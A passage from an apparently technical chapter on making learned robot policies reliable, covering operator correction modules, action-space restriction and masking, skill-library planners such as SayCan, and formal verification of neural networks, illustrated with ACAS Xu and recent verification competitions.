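Here s is the typical error in the reading, and V is the squared error of the estimate the policy makes from the arm's position. For one kind of policy, the square root of V was about 6.5 mm. With reading errors of 12 mm, α is 42 / (42 + 144), or 0.23, so for a given arm position the policy follows less than a quarter of any change in the reading.

This apparent protection against bad readings largely disappears when the policy controls the arm. The arm's position then reflects where the policy has been steering, not where a demonstrator saw the object, much as the brake light came to reflect the network's own braking. Malili shifted the object reading by a constant 10 mm, and all 15 policies that qualified for the test followed the shift more closely than α predicted. On a task with a drinks can, a policy trained without noise succeeded 100% of the time when given perfect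 readings, while policies trained with errors of 6, 12 and 24 mm succeeded 88%, 65% and 22% of the time. Success fell much less with a simpler type of network. The experiments don't establish whether the low weight caused the failures, because the weight always fell as the training noise rose.

More varied demonstrations address the cause of the problem, because a policy can't rely on a fixed table height if the height changes. Zhao and colleagues collected 30 demonstrations at each centimetre from 75 to 84 cm, but the success rate was only 12% at the test heights of 72 and 90 cm. Both heights were outside the training range, so the result is little evidence of how well a policy would do at heights between those in its training data. Xue and colleagues had more success with varied surroundings. After training in eight scenes, their wide-angle policy lifted the cup in more than 95% of trials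 in new scenes.

A teacher can also point out which features matter. In *CIVIL*, Dai, Ramirez Sanchez and colleagues (2025) explain that if a cup always stands beside a bowl during demonstrations, a robot may learn to reach for a place next to the bowl rather than for the cup. They had teachers attach markers to the important objects and describe in words what they were doing. The training program used this information to filter the images, and the trained robot needed neither markers nor descriptions. The method did better than the alternatives they tested, especially in new situations. It depends on the teacher knowing which features matter, as Horswill did with Polly.

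### Corrections from an operator

Expert corrections supply the examples that ordinary demonstrations lack. In the DAgger method, the learning policy acts, and an expert then says what it should have done in the situations it reached. For the driving network, the expert would label many images "brake" even though the light was off, so the false rule would no longer fit the data. However, DAgger can take a lot of the expert's time. In de Haan and colleagues' experiments, it needed hundreds of expert answers on one simple control task and tens of thousands on another to match their own method.

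Guo, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Deploying Embodied Model with Online Residual Imitation*, published in November 2026, reduced this work by leaving the main policy unchanged. An operator watches the robot and takes over when it goes wrong. A small additional network, the correction module, learns from these takeovers while the robot is in use, and the robot carries out the sum of the two outputs:

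a = a_b + Δ

Here a_b is the action of the main policy, or base model, and Δ is the correction. If the operator's action is a_h, the module should learn Δ = a_h − a_b.

It seems natural to show the module the action it has to correct. Suppose the base model wants to move a plug 10 mm to the right, but the operator moves it 4 mm. The correction is −6 mm. If the base model had wanted to move it 12 mm, the correction would have been −8 mm. A module that sees the base action can fit both cases with the rule

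Δ = 4 − a_b

The sum is then always 4 mm, whatever the base model outputs. The module cancels the base model's output, so it must predict the whole action from the images, with only a handful of takeovers to train on.

Guo and colleagues proved that this holds in general. If the module may be any function of its inputs, and the base action a_b is one of them, then learning the correction is mathematically the same problem as learning the operator's action from scratch, no matter how much data there is. Subtracting a_b from any solution f for the operator's action gives a solution f − a_b for the correction with the same training error, and adding a_b to any solution for the correction gives one for the action.

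The theorem doesn't prove that withholding the base action is enough. The module still receives the camera images and the arm's state, and a sufficiently powerful network might predict the base action from these and cancel it. The practical argument for withholding it is that a small network can easily copy an input but can't easily reproduce a large model. Guo and colleagues' module receives the size of the base model's intended step, but not its direction.

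They tested this choice in a simulated task in which a robot places a soft thermal pad on a target. The base model succeeded in 57.5% of trials, and adding the correction module raised this to 95.0%. When the module also received the base action, success fell to 40.0%, worse than with no module. The gripper often hovered over the target, moving slightly back and forth until time ran out. The pad still overlapped the target more on average than it did with the base model alone (50.9% against 39.3%).

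Another training detail accounted for much of the gain. Operators move slowly near a target, so a module that copies them learns to move slowly too. Guo and colleagues kept the operator's path but used the base model's step length. Without this change, the success rate was 77.5%.

A real arm had to insert three kinds of plug into a power strip, with ten trials for each. The base model, π0.5, had learned from five hours of demonstrations. Each of the other methods used two hours of human work.

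| Method | USB | Two-pin | Three-pin | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model alone | 0% | 10% | 20% | 10.0% |
| Base model retrained on the takeovers (HG-DAgger) | 10% | 10% | 40% | 20.0% |
| Trial-and-error learning with human help (HIL-SERL) | 0% | 10% | 0% | 3.3% |
| Base model with correction module | 40% | 50% | 70% | 53.3% |

In the plug experiment, successes rose from 3 in 30 trials (10.0%) to 16 in 30 (53.3%). That is a large improvement for two hours' work, but a robot that misses the socket nearly half the time is not ready for a factory. The experiment did not test a version in which the module received the base action as input, so the evidence for withholding it comes from the simulated pad task. Guo and colleagues used the full method in two robot competitions, one for folding clothes and one for placing the thermal pad, and won both. In the thermal pad competition, average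 overlap on the real robot rose from 43.7% to 75.1%.

They adapted the idea to GPT-6 Astra, a general model that they could use only through its interface and could not retrain. After a takeover, a program added the arm's starting and ending positions to the model's next prompt. This raised success on one task in LIBERO-Plus, a set of simulated household tasks, from 94.8% to 99.6%. The task was putting a mug in a microwave, and the prompts contained human corrections as well as instructions. On a harder task, attaching a camera to a tripod, success rose from 0% to 50%.

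The prompt also included the model's own previous target, the kind of information that Guo and colleagues withheld from the correction module. Including it here is consistent with withholding it there, because no small network was learning to cancel the target. After two or three corrections of the same mistake, the model often stopped making it. But Guo and colleagues found that this method could not handle fine work that needs continuous adjustment, because the model produces only occasional goal positions.

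## Limiting which actions a robot can choose

Designers can also make a robot more reliable by changing its outputs. Zhao and colleagues' pen policy, for example, coped with a moved table only when its actions were movements relative to the gripper's current position. There are four main ways to limit or rearrange a robot's actions. Take a car whose steering has 21 positions, from −1 for full left to 1 for full right, in steps of 0.1:

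- A coarser set of actions leaves the car only a few of these positions, such as −0.2, 0 and 0.2.
- A different way of expressing the actions has the car choose a change, such as "0.1 further right". It can still reach all 21 positions.
- An action mask keeps all 21 positions on the list but removes some of them in each state, such as those far from the current position.
- A skill library is a list of tested behaviours, such as "turn left at the next junction". The car chooses one, and a separate program works the steering.

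Removing actions never improves the best possible policy, because a robot with the full set could still use only the smaller one. If a restricted robot does better in an experiment, either its training must have found a better policy in the time available or its policy must have transferred better from simulation to hardware.

### Ten choices instead of 22

*Action Space Reduction Strategies for Reinforcement Learning in Autonomous Driving* (Delavari, Khanzada and Kwon, 2025) compared nine sets of actions in the driving simulator CARLA. The car learned by reinforcement learning, which is trial and error guided by a numerical reward. Each action paired a steering position with a throttle setting of 0 or 0.2. Steering between −0.5 and 0.5 has 11 positions, which gives 22 actions. The full range, from −1 to 1, gives 42 actions.

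The mask allows only steering positions within 0.2 of the current one. If the steering is at 0.1, the positions −0.1, 0, 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3 remain, and with two throttle settings that makes ten actions. Fewer remain when the steering is at either end of its range. The network still has 22 outputs, but the car can't choose the masked ones.

In the relative scheme, the network has only ten outputs, which combine five steering changes, from −0.2 to 0.2, with the two throttle settings. The mask and the relative scheme allow the same moves except near the ends of the steering range. A third version also has ten actions, but its five steering values, from −0.2 to 0.2, are fixed positions rather than changes.

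Delavari and colleagues counted the training steps each version needed to reach 60% of the highest average reward that any version achieved. They also tested five versions on 11 routes, with five runs on each. The last column is the sum of each version's results across the types of route.

| Actions | Choices at a time | Training steps to target | Runs completed, out of 55 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relative changes, range ±0.5 | 10 | 1.02 million | 43 |
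| Five fixed positions | 10 | 1.41 million | 35 |
| Relative changes, range ±1 | 10 | 1.66 million | 20 |
| Full set, range ±0.5 | 22 | 1.88 million | 35 |
| Mask on the full set, range ±0.5 | 10 | 2.75 million | 35 |

The robot reached the target almost twice as fast using the relative scheme with the ±0.5 range as it did using the full set, with at least comparable success. Results varied a lot by route. On routes with one turn, the robot completed 75% of runs with the full set, 70% with the relative scheme and only 25% with the mask. On straight roads, it completed every run with the relative scheme and the mask, but only half with the full set. On the full training route, it completed 80% of runs with the relative scheme and 100% with the full set, the mask and the fixed positions.

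The difference between 43 and 35 completed runs is weak evidence. In the tests, the car always took the action its network rated highest, and most of the success rates are what we would expect if it completed either all five runs on a route or none. The 55 runs may therefore provide little more evidence than 11 independent runs would.

The training speeds are more informative, because they show that the number of choices can't be the whole explanation. Three versions offered ten choices within the ±0.5 range, but one took 2.7 times as long to train as another. Delavari and colleagues had expected the mask to speed up training, but the version that used it was the slowest of the five. A likely reason is that a relative action changes the steering by the same amount whatever its current position. If the car drifts slightly to the left, "0.1 further right" is a good correction both in a bend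 and on a straight. With absolute positions, the network has to learn a different correction for each bend.

Restricting the actions too much also did harm. Two fixed sets with only three steering positions did poorly in training, which Delavari and colleagues attributed to the car's limited ability to manoeuvre. All three versions with the wider range of ±1 were less stable in training than those with the narrower range.

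### The same movements under different commands

Two larger studies from 2026 kept the robot's possible movements much the same and changed only how the policy expressed them. In *Benchmarking Action Spaces in Reinforcement Learning for Vision-based Robotic Manipulation*, Azimi, Farrahi and colleagues (2026) trained a seven-joint arm to pick up a small block and to push it. Every version of the picking policy produced eight numbers at each step, seven for the arm and one for the gripper. The arm's seven numbers could be joint velocities, changes in the joint angles, or one of two kinds of command for the gripper's pose (its position and tilt).

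In simulation, all four versions learned to pick up the block in at least 98% of trials. The researchers then ran the policies on a real arm, with 12 picking trials and ten pushing trials for each:

| What the policy commands | Successful picks | Median distance pushed |
|---|---|---|
| Joint velocities | 12 of 12 | 40.5 cm |
| Changes in joint angles | 12 of 12 | 10.4 cm |
| Changes in gripper pose | 5 of 12 | 5.0 cm |
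| Velocity of gripper pose | 0 of 12 | 0 cm |

Azimi and colleagues explain that a computer has to convert every gripper command into joint angles, a calculation called inverse kinematics. If the real arm's dimensions differ slightly from the simulated ones, the angles come out slightly wrong. Also, in some arm positions, a small gripper movement requires a large, sudden joint movement. A simulated motor can carry it out, but a real one may not keep up.

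The trials used a single block, and 12 successes in 12 trials are compatible with a failure rate of up to 22%. Joint velocity was not the best choice for the pushing task, where it had a median of eight collisions, mostly from hitting the block's edges hard. A hand-written picking script also succeeded every time. It took about 16 seconds, compared with 3.6 for the joint-velocity policy, but a factory might not need learning to pick up one known block in view of the camera.

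Feng, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Demystifying Action Space Design for Robotic Manipulation Policies*, studied learning from demonstrations. They trained more than 500 models and ran over 13,000 trials on real robots. Their policies commanded either joint angles or the gripper's pose, and gave each either as an absolute target or as a change. They used two kinds of network. A regression network gives a single best answer, while a generative one can represent several good answers to the same situation. The average scores, out of 100, were:

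| What the policy commands | Regression, absolute | Regression, relative | Generative, absolute | Generative, relative |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gripper pose | 63.4 | 78.4 | 71.9 | 82.9 |
| Joint angles | 71.2 | 79.7 | 79.6 | 88.0 |

Relative commands did better in all four comparisons, by 8 to 15 points, but the position they were measured from also mattered. These policies plan a series of positions at once, often covering a second or more. Suppose the series has 30 steps and every number is 1 mm too large. If each number is a change from the previous step, the errors add up and the gripper ends 30 mm off target. If each is a change from the gripper's position at the start of the series, the gripper ends 1 mm off. Feng and colleagues found that measuring from the start improved performance by about 10% on average.

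Feng and colleagues found that commanding joint angles generally worked better than commanding gripper poses when they trained a policy for one robot with plenty of data. Gripper commands became more competitive, and sometimes better, when they combined data from two kinds of robot or adapted a pretrained model. In the pen task, by contrast, policies that commanded changes in joint angles failed once the table or pen holder moved. A difference in testing partly explains this contrast. Feng and colleagues placed objects on the same six-by-six grid in training and testing, so their joint commands did well in a workspace that the training data already covered.

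These studies suggest that for action sets this small, expressing the actions well matters more than having fewer of them. Azimi and colleagues' four versions all output the same number of values, but their success rates on the real arm ranged from 0% to 100%. In the driving study, replacing 22 actions with ten fixed ones reduced the training steps by a quarter, while using ten relative actions instead reduced them by nearly half.

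### Why masks can speed up learning

A mask works on the probabilities with which a policy picks its actions. The network gives each action a score z, and the mask ν is 1 for a valid action and 0 for an invalid one:

π(a | s) = ν(s, a) exp(z_a) / Σ ν(s, j) exp(z_j)

The sum runs over all actions j. Suppose a tray robot outside a lift would go forward with probability 0.5, wait with 0.3 and press the button with 0.2. If someone is standing in front of it, the mask removes "go forward", and the other two probabilities rise to 0.6 and 0.4.

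Without a mask, the robot would have to learn by trial and error when each action is useless. Zabounidis, Siegelmann and colleagues (2026), in *Overcoming Valid Action Suppression in Unmasked Policy Gradient Algorithms*, showed that this can do lasting damage. Take the action "enter the lift", which only works at an open lift:

1. Early in training, the robot tries the action in the corridor, where it achieves nothing, and the training program lowers its score.
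2. The network processes the corridor and the lift lobby in much the same way, so the score falls in the lobby too.
3. By the time the robot first stands in front of an open lift, it hardly ever tries to enter.

They proved that, under certain conditions, the probability of the action in the place where it first becomes valid is at most

e^(−K) / n

where n is the number of actions and K is the accumulated downward push from everywhere else. With 43 actions, the probability starts at 1/43, or 2.3%, and K = 5.5 is enough to bring it below 0.01%. The researchers saw such a collapse in Craftax, a computer game with 43 actions in which the player has to go down staircases. Without a mask, the probability of descending at a staircase fell below 0.01% within 50 million frames, and it stayed below 1% for more than 100 million. With a mask, it remained at 50% or more, because the player never tried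 to descend anywhere else and so the program had no failures to learn from.

The unmasked player eventually recovered. With the strongest of the three networks, its final score was 43.9, compared with 45.6 for the masked player, so the mask's main benefit was shorter training. The driving mask didn't shorten training. It removed steering positions that were too far away at that moment, but choosing one of them wasn't useless, as trying to descend without a staircase is.

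### Masks for continuous actions

Many robot actions, such as a speed or the thrust of a propeller, can take any value within a range, so there is no list from which to remove items. Stolz, Krasowski and colleagues (2024), in *Excluding the Irrelevant*, proposed three masks for this case. The ray mask shrinks the full range of actions to fit the allowed range, along straight lines from the centre of the allowed range:

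a′ = c + (λ_r / λ)(a − c)

Here a is the action the policy proposes, a′ is the one the robot carries out, and c is the centre of the allowed set. Measured from c in the direction of a, λ_r is the distance to the edge of the allowed set and λ is the distance to the edge of the full set.

Suppose a tray robot can drive at up to 2 metres per second but is limited to 1 when a person is nearby. The allowed speeds then run from 0 to 1, so their centre, c, is 0.5. For any proposed speed above 0.5, λ_r is 0.5 and λ is 1.5, so the mask reduces the proposal's distance from c to a third. A proposal of 2 becomes 1, 1.25 becomes 0.75, and 0.8 becomes 0.6, even though 0.8 was already allowed. Speeds below 0.5 stay the same.

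Different proposals always lead to different speeds, so the training program can still distinguish them. A run-time filter that replaced each forbidden speed with the nearest allowed one would turn both 1.25 and 2 into 1. *Safe Reinforcement Learning using Action Projection* (2025) calls this effect action aliasing.

Stolz and colleagues tested their masks on four simulated tasks. In one, a point had to reach a goal without hitting an obstacle or the boundary, and 70% of its actions were allowed on average. The average score was −71 without a mask, −20 with the ray mask and 19 with the best of the three masks. In another task, a drone had to hold its position, and only about a quarter of its actions were allowed on average. Without a mask, it never learned a useful policy.

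The fourth task, a walking robot, shows that a mask can have drawbacks. The researchers limited the combined output of the robot's six motors, as a battery might. Only about 8% of the full range of actions respected this limit, and any violation ended the attempt, so the unmasked robot learned almost nothing. When they removed the limit, the unmasked robot did slightly better than the one with the ray mask, but nearly all its actions would have broken the limit. The mask had ruled out some better ways of walking, though a robot with that battery couldn't have used them. The mask also made computation take 2.7 times as long.

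The ray mask requires the set of allowed actions to be convex, meaning that a straight line between any two allowed actions passes only through allowed actions. A bed parked in the middle of a corridor breaks this condition. The robot may steer left or right of the bed, but the action halfway between the two steers it into the bed. The designer would have to make the robot choose a side first and then apply the mask. The mask also requires working out the allowed set for every state, which can take more computing time than the mask saves in training.

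### When nobody supplies the mask

Computer games and simulators can report exactly which actions are valid. A physical robot often has no source for this information, which is a problem if its policy was trained with a mask. When Zabounidis and colleagues removed the mask after training, the score in Craftax fell from 45.6 to −0.9 because the policy had never had to learn when an action was valid.

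To fix this, they trained the same network to predict the mask as well. This version scored 48.8 with the true mask and 43.2 with only its own predictions, about the same as a player trained without any mask. An engineer can also inspect the predictions and correct them.

The predictions were about 99% accurate, but a predictor can have high average accuracy and still have a serious fault. If an action is valid in only one state in 200, a predictor that always rules it out is right 99.5% of the time, but the robot can never take that action. Zabounidis and colleagues therefore gave more weight to errors that would change the policy's actions, and they advise designers to concentrate on actions that are rarely valid but necessary.

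*Neuro-symbolic Action Masking for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Han, Dastani and Wang, 2026) addresses a case in which the designer knows the rules but the program can't yet interpret its inputs. In one of the paper's puzzles, a form of Sudoku with images of handwritten digits, the program starts with the rule that a number may not appear twice in a row or column, but it doesn't know which image shows which number. After each move, it learns only whether the result broke a rule. It gradually uses this feedback to learn to recognise the digits and mask the forbidden moves. On a five-by-five grid, 2.5% of its final attempts included a forbidden move, compared with 53.7% for the next best method.

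This approach would suit a robot whose rules are easy to write down but whose camera images are hard to interpret. But the rules have to be correct, and Han and colleagues left the problem of wrong or unknown rules for later work. Even a rate of 2.5% is too high if a forbidden move could injure someone.

The remaining option is to discover the mask by trying actions. *Confessions of a Masked MDP* (Reboul, Croissant and Halconruy, 2026) gives limits on how much reward a learner loses this way in a simplified model. An invalid action ends the attempt, and each action tried reveals an exact score for how far it was from being valid. The score depends on d unknown numbers. A learner that never repeats a known mistake makes at most d mistakes, since each one gives it new information about these numbers. If an attempt has H steps and each step earns at most 1, the learner loses at most dH in total.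 With d = 20 and H = 10, that is 200. In the worst case, any learner's expected loss is at least about a quarter of that.

The loss also depends on where the learner runs its tests. In one example, a robot has to find the one right door among many. If it tries an invalid door at the start, it loses all ten points. Some other doors lead to a longer route that earns a point at most steps and ends at a second set of doors, where the robot can test the same choices. A wrong choice there still leaves it with eight points.

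A learner that assumes every untested action will work never takes this route, because the route earns at most nine points and a door at the start might earn ten. Reboul and colleagues therefore developed a method that plans where to test. A physical robot is likewise better tested at low speed, in an empty room or in simulation, because an invalid action may break something, not just end the attempt.

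### Choosing from a list of skills

The actions described so far are small movements, and a robot needs hundreds of them to clear a table. A skill library groups these movements into skills such as "pick up the sponge". Engineers can train and test each skill separately, and a planner only has to choose which skill to use next.

Ahn, Brohan and colleagues (2022), in *Do As I Can, Not As I Say*, used a language model as the planner. Their system, SayCan, controlled a wheeled robot with one arm in an office kitchen. A language model knows a lot about how people clean up a spill, but it may suggest a vacuum cleaner that the robot doesn't have. SayCan therefore doesn't let the model write its own plan. The model only scores the skills on the list, and the robot chooses the skill π with the highest product

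p(skill π is useful for the instruction) × p(skill π succeeds from the current state)

The first number comes from the language model. The second comes from a network that has learned from trials how often each skill succeeds in different situations. Multiplying the two numbers assumes that a skill that fails makes no progress.

Suppose that someone has spilled a drink and asks for help, and that no sponge is in view. The scores might be:

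| Skill | Usefulness | Chance of success | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pick up the sponge | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.05 |
| Find a sponge | 0.3 | 0.9 | 0.27 |
| Find an apple | 0.01 | 0.9 | 0.009 |

The language model scores picking up the sponge highest, but the robot can't do that yet, so it looks for a sponge first. SayCan then adds this step to the model's input and scores the whole list again. Once the sponge is in view, the chance of picking it up rises, and SayCan selects that skill. The process ends when the model gives the highest score to "done".

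Ahn and colleagues drew up 551 skills and used the ones that worked best. A list of 551 skills allows about 5 × 10^13 five-step plans. Because SayCan chooses one step at a time, it needs only 551 products for each step, or 2,755 in all. But it doesn't look ahead, so it may choose a promising first step that makes a later one impossible.

Researchers tested SayCan on 101 instructions. In a mock kitchen, where the robot had trained, it chose a suitable plan for 84% of the instructions and completed 74%. In the real kitchen, it chose a suitable plan for 81% and completed 60%. Without the estimates of success, it chose a suitable plan for only 67% in the mock kitchen. When the researchers gave each whole instruction directly to the low-level policy, it completed none. Replacing an older language model with the better one they mainly used raised the share of completed instructions from 61% to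 74%, without any change to the skills.

A plan can be correct and still fail if the robot's skills are unreliable. When the researchers added skills for opening and closing drawers, SayCan planned all 21 test instructions correctly, but the robot completed only 33% of them. Small failure rates compound over a long plan. If each of five skills succeeds 80% of the time, the whole plan succeeds 0.8^5, or about 33%, of the time, however good the planner is. SayCan also had no separate check on whether a skill had worked, so it could respond to a failure only through the next round of success estimates.

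Newer systems rely less on a fixed list. *MaskHarness-WAM* (2026) uses one learned policy for all the short steps of a long task. Each call gives the policy a short instruction and an outline of the target object in the camera image. This outline is also called a mask, but it marks an object and doesn't remove any actions. The policy produces a short series of movements for two arms with seven joints each. The system can take requests that nobody put on a list, but it is harder to test because engineers can't check every combination of instruction and object.

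Guo and colleagues' experiment with GPT-6 Astra went further by letting the model choose goal positions for the arm instead of named skills. As in SayCan, both designs use a planner with broad judgement to decide what to do and a narrow controller to carry it out. But their planners have many more options than SayCan's, so less is known in advance about what the robot might do.

### What a limited set leaves out

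A restricted set of actions may leave out one that the robot needs. Every action in Delavari and colleagues' driving study combines steering with one of two throttle settings, and none brakes, so the car can slow down only by coasting. That may be enough on their test routes, but if a pedestrian stepped into the road, the car could not stop quickly, however much more it was trained.

Adding a missing skill to a library is fairly easy once someone notices the gap, as it was with the drawers. The robot can't reliably notice the gap itself. SayCan always chooses the skill with the highest product, even if every product is low. A designer could set a minimum product below which the robot stops and asks for help. This threshold would need testing, because a language model's scores rank the skills but don't measure how often the top-ranked skill is right.

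A mask can remove the best action. With the driving mask, a car going straight needs three decisions to move its steering from 0 to 0.5, passing through 0.2 and 0.4, instead of the one it would need with the full set of actions. This limit makes ordinary driving smoother, but it delays a swerve when something falls off the lorry ahead. The designer could widen the mask when an obstacle is close, but the mask would then depend on an obstacle detector, and the narrow limit would stay in place if the detector missed the obstacle.

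A mask may remove every action. Without a fallback, the formula for masked probabilities then divides zero by zero and the robot has no action to take. Delavari and colleagues describe an earlier lane-changing system by Krasowski and colleagues that masked any manoeuvre that might meet another car's possible future positions. If no safe manoeuvre remained, an adaptive cruise control took over. The system avoided all collisions in tests on recorded traffic.

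Skills that are safe on their own can also be dangerous in combination. Suppose that a kitchen robot has one skill for putting a cloth on the nearest flat surface and another for switching on the hob. Engineers test the first with the hob off and the second with nothing on the hob, and find no problem. If a planner uses the first skill when the hob is the nearest surface, and then uses the second, the cloth may catch fire. SayCan doesn't guard against this. It multiplies a skill's estimated usefulness for the instruction by its estimated chance of success, and both skills may score highly because neither number measures harm.

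Testing every combination of skills soon becomes impractical. At one minute per trial, testing each of 551 skills 50 times takes about 19 days. Testing each of the 303,601 ordered pairs 50 times would take nearly 29 years, and would still miss harm that depends on three skills in a row.

A mask on the robot's skills can prevent a fire by removing "switch on the hob" whenever something, such as a cloth, is lying on it. This works only if the designer thinks of the rule and the robot detects the object. The designer can instead forbid the dangerous state, here any object on a hot hob, rather than list dangerous pairs of skills. One such rule covers every sequence of skills that could lead to that state, provided the robot can predict which of its actions would cause it.

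## Proving and enforcing safe behaviour inside a stated domain

A rule such as "never leave an object on a hot hob" protects people only if the robot's policy follows it. If the policy is a table with eight rows, an engineer can check it by reading it. A neural network has no such table, and its inputs can take infinitely many values, so engineers use a program called a verifier. The verifier tries to prove that the network follows the rule for every input within stated limits, or to find an input for which the network violates it. This works best for networks with few inputs and outputs. The field's standard example comes from aviation.

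### Forty-five small networks

ACAS Xu advises an unmanned aircraft how to turn when another aircraft comes near. Its developers stored the advice in a table of more than 2 gigabytes, which was a concern because the system has to run on certified aircraft hardware (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017, *Reluplex*). Researchers trained neural networks as a possible replacement, and these need less than 3 megabytes.

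The advice depends on seven quantities. Two of these are the previous advice, which has five possible values, and the time until the aircraft lose their vertical separation, for which the designers used nine values. A separate network handles each of the 5 × 9 = 45 combinations. Each network takes the other five quantities as inputs: the distance to the intruder, its direction, its heading and the speeds of the two aircraft. The network scores five advisories: "clear of conflict", a weak or strong left turn, and a weak or strong right turn. The system chooses the advisory with the lowest score.

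Engineers had tested the system in 1.5 million simulated encounters. If a test of that size produces no failures, the rule of three puts the failure rate below about two in a million for that mix of encounters. But a network could still give bad advice for a small range of inputs between the tested ones.

One rule that Katz and colleagues checked concerns an intruder that is close, straight ahead and approaching:

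| Input | Limits |
|---|---|
| Distance to the intruder | 457 to 549 m |
| Direction of the intruder | Within 3.4° of straight ahead |
| Heading of the intruder | Head-on, or up to 2.4° off to one side |
| Own speed | At least 299 m/s |
| Intruder's speed | At least 293 m/s |

When all five limits hold, "clear of conflict" must not have the lowest score. Katz and colleagues proved this for 42 of the networks. They left out three networks that handle cases where the previous advice was "clear of conflict" and the aircraft would keep their vertical separation for a minute or more.

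### Searching for a counterexample

Katz and colleagues' verifier, Reluplex, searches for an input that lies within the limits and breaks the rule. If there is none, the rule holds. Each of the network's 300 internal units adds up its weighted inputs. If the sum is positive, the unit is on and outputs the sum. Otherwise it is off and outputs zero. Once every unit is fixed as on or off, only linear equations and inequalities remain, which computers solve quickly. But 300 units have 2^300, or about 10^90, combinations of on and off.

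A network with two units shows how a verifier can avoid most of these combinations. Its single input x lies between 0 and 3, and its output is

y = max(0, x) − max(0, x − 1)

The rule is that y never exceeds 1.

1. Because x is never negative, the first unit always passes x on, and the verifier needn't consider it further.
2. The second unit may be on or off, so the verifier splits the problem into two cases.
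3. If the unit is off, x is at most 1 and y = x, so y is at most 1.
4. If the unit is on, y = x − (x − 1) = 1.

Neither case contains a counterexample, so the rule holds for all of the infinitely many values of x. The verifier checked two cases instead of four.

Reluplex also delayed splitting. It temporarily allowed a unit's output not to match its input, repaired the mismatch, and split only after five repairs to the same unit. For the rule about the approaching intruder, it made 52,080 splits over the 42 networks, or about 1,240 per network, and took just under eight hours in total.

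Narrow input limits shorten the search because they fix many units as on or off before it starts. The limits in the table cover about one part in 40 million of the networks' full input range. Reluplex ran out of time on a rule that covered the full range of one network. Katz and colleagues also tested whether the advice stays the same when all five inputs vary slightly around a chosen point. For one point, the proof took 6 seconds when each input could vary by up to 0.01, and about four hours when each could vary by up to 0.1.

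Some of the rules turned out to be false. One rule required a network to advise either "clear of conflict" or a continued weak left turn when the vertical separation was large, but Reluplex found an input for which the network advised something else. The original table gave different advice from the network, and the developers planned to retrain it. Another rule was itself at fault. It failed on 35 networks, but Katz and colleagues reported that the behaviour was acceptable, because the networks tend to repeat their previous advice.

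Even a proved rule may contribute little to safety. At the speeds in the table, the aircraft approach each other at more than 590 metres per second and would meet in under a second. A strong turn of 3° per second would move an aircraft sideways by less than 7 metres in that time. The proof rules out absurd advice in an emergency. To show that the advice prevents collisions, engineers would also need a proof about how the aircraft move, which Katz and colleagues left for later work.

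### What verifiers can settle now

Researchers compare verifiers in an annual competition. Eight teams took part in 2025 (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025, *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*), and the July 2026 results cover 13 tools (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026, *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*). The organisers counted a check as settled if the tool proved the rule or found a counterexample within the time limit.

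| What the networks do | Inputs | Parameters | Checks settled by the best tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advise aircraft (ACAS Xu) | 5 | 13,000 | 186 of 186 |
| Certify that a controller stays safe | 2 to 6 | 1,000 to 4,000 | 12 of 12 |
| Draw a road scene and estimate a distance from it | 5 | 500,000 to 68 million | 20 of 21 |
| Classify small photographs (CIFAR-100) | 3,072 | 2.5 to 3.8 million | 160 of 200 |

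Three tools settled all the ACAS Xu checks within the limit of 116 seconds per check, proving 139 rules and refuting 47. The checks included the full-range rule that Reluplex had failed to settle.

The number of inputs seems to matter more than the size of the network. The road-scene networks have up to 68 million parameters but only five inputs, and the best tools settled nearly all the checks on them. This comparison with the photograph checks is loose, because the tools had about 17 minutes on average for each road-scene check and 100 seconds for each photograph check. The developers of the winning tool, who proposed the photograph checks, had also left out any that a simpler method could prove.

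A CIFAR-100 photograph has 3,072 inputs, as many as one of Polly's 64 × 48-pixel camera images. But the rules for photographs are much weaker than the rules for aircraft. A typical rule is that a network's answer stays the same if every pixel changes slightly. One classifier in the competition, trained to be easy to verify, recognised 83.5% of its test images, and a leading verifier could prove that 66.0% would stay correct if each pixel changed by up to 2/255 of its range. A similar classifier recognised 57.2%, and 35.5% were proved to stay correct under changes of up to 8/255, or about 3%. Nobody has a comparably simple way to write down "every possible picture of a corridor with a person in it", so an engineer can't yet state the rule that a camera-guided tray robot most needs.

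Verifiers are programs, so they can have faults too. The competition recorded 94 wrong or unsupported answers from one established tool and one such answer from the overall winner. Vibecheck, which came second, had none. Its two developers built it in two months with Claude Code, an AI coding agent. Reluplex used rounded arithmetic for speed, and Katz and colleagues acknowledged that this fell short of a strict guarantee. Ladner and colleagues want future tools to write out their proofs so that a separate program can check them.

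### If the conditions hold

All these proofs have the same form. For a domain D and a network N, they establish that

for every input x: if x is in D, then N(x) obeys the rule

Goldberg's squeeze plans and Horswill's column tracing both came with a guarantee of this kind. The proof doesn't cover what happens outside D. It also covers only the numbers the network receives, which may be wrong. If an intruder is 500 metres ahead but a faulty sensor reports 5 kilometres, the network may advise "clear of conflict" without breaking the rule, because the reported distance lies outside the limits.

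The remaining risk depends on how often the conditions fail. Suppose engineers prove that a tray robot never hits anyone while its conditions hold. If the conditions fail on one trip in 1,000, and the robot hits someone on a tenth of those trips, it still hits someone once every 10,000 trips on average.

Engineers can combine several conditional guarantees. In *A Three-Layer Probabilistic Assume-Guarantee Architecture Is Structurally Required*, Bensalem, Dong and colleagues (2026) describe a scheme for robots and other agents directed by a language model. It uses three checks, and each assumes what the one before it guarantees. In their example, a caregiver asks a service robot to visit three rooms, offer water and not disturb anyone's rest. The first check compares the plan with the request and the building's rules, and rejects a plan that enters a room during rest hours. The second uses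 the robot's sensors to decide whether it may act under current conditions. It blocks the visit to room 15, where a clinical procedure is under way, but allows the robot to use a dim corridor below a set speed. The third controls the robot's motion.

If the three checks succeed with probabilities p₁, p₂ and p₃, the probability that all of them succeed is at least

p₁ + p₂ + p₃ − 2

If each probability is 0.99, this gives at least 0.97, even if the failures are related. If each is 0.6, the lower bound is −0.2, which is no help. Bensalem and colleagues present the scheme as a proposal and list estimating such probabilities as an open problem, because successive events in a robot's work are not independent.

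### Writing the domain down

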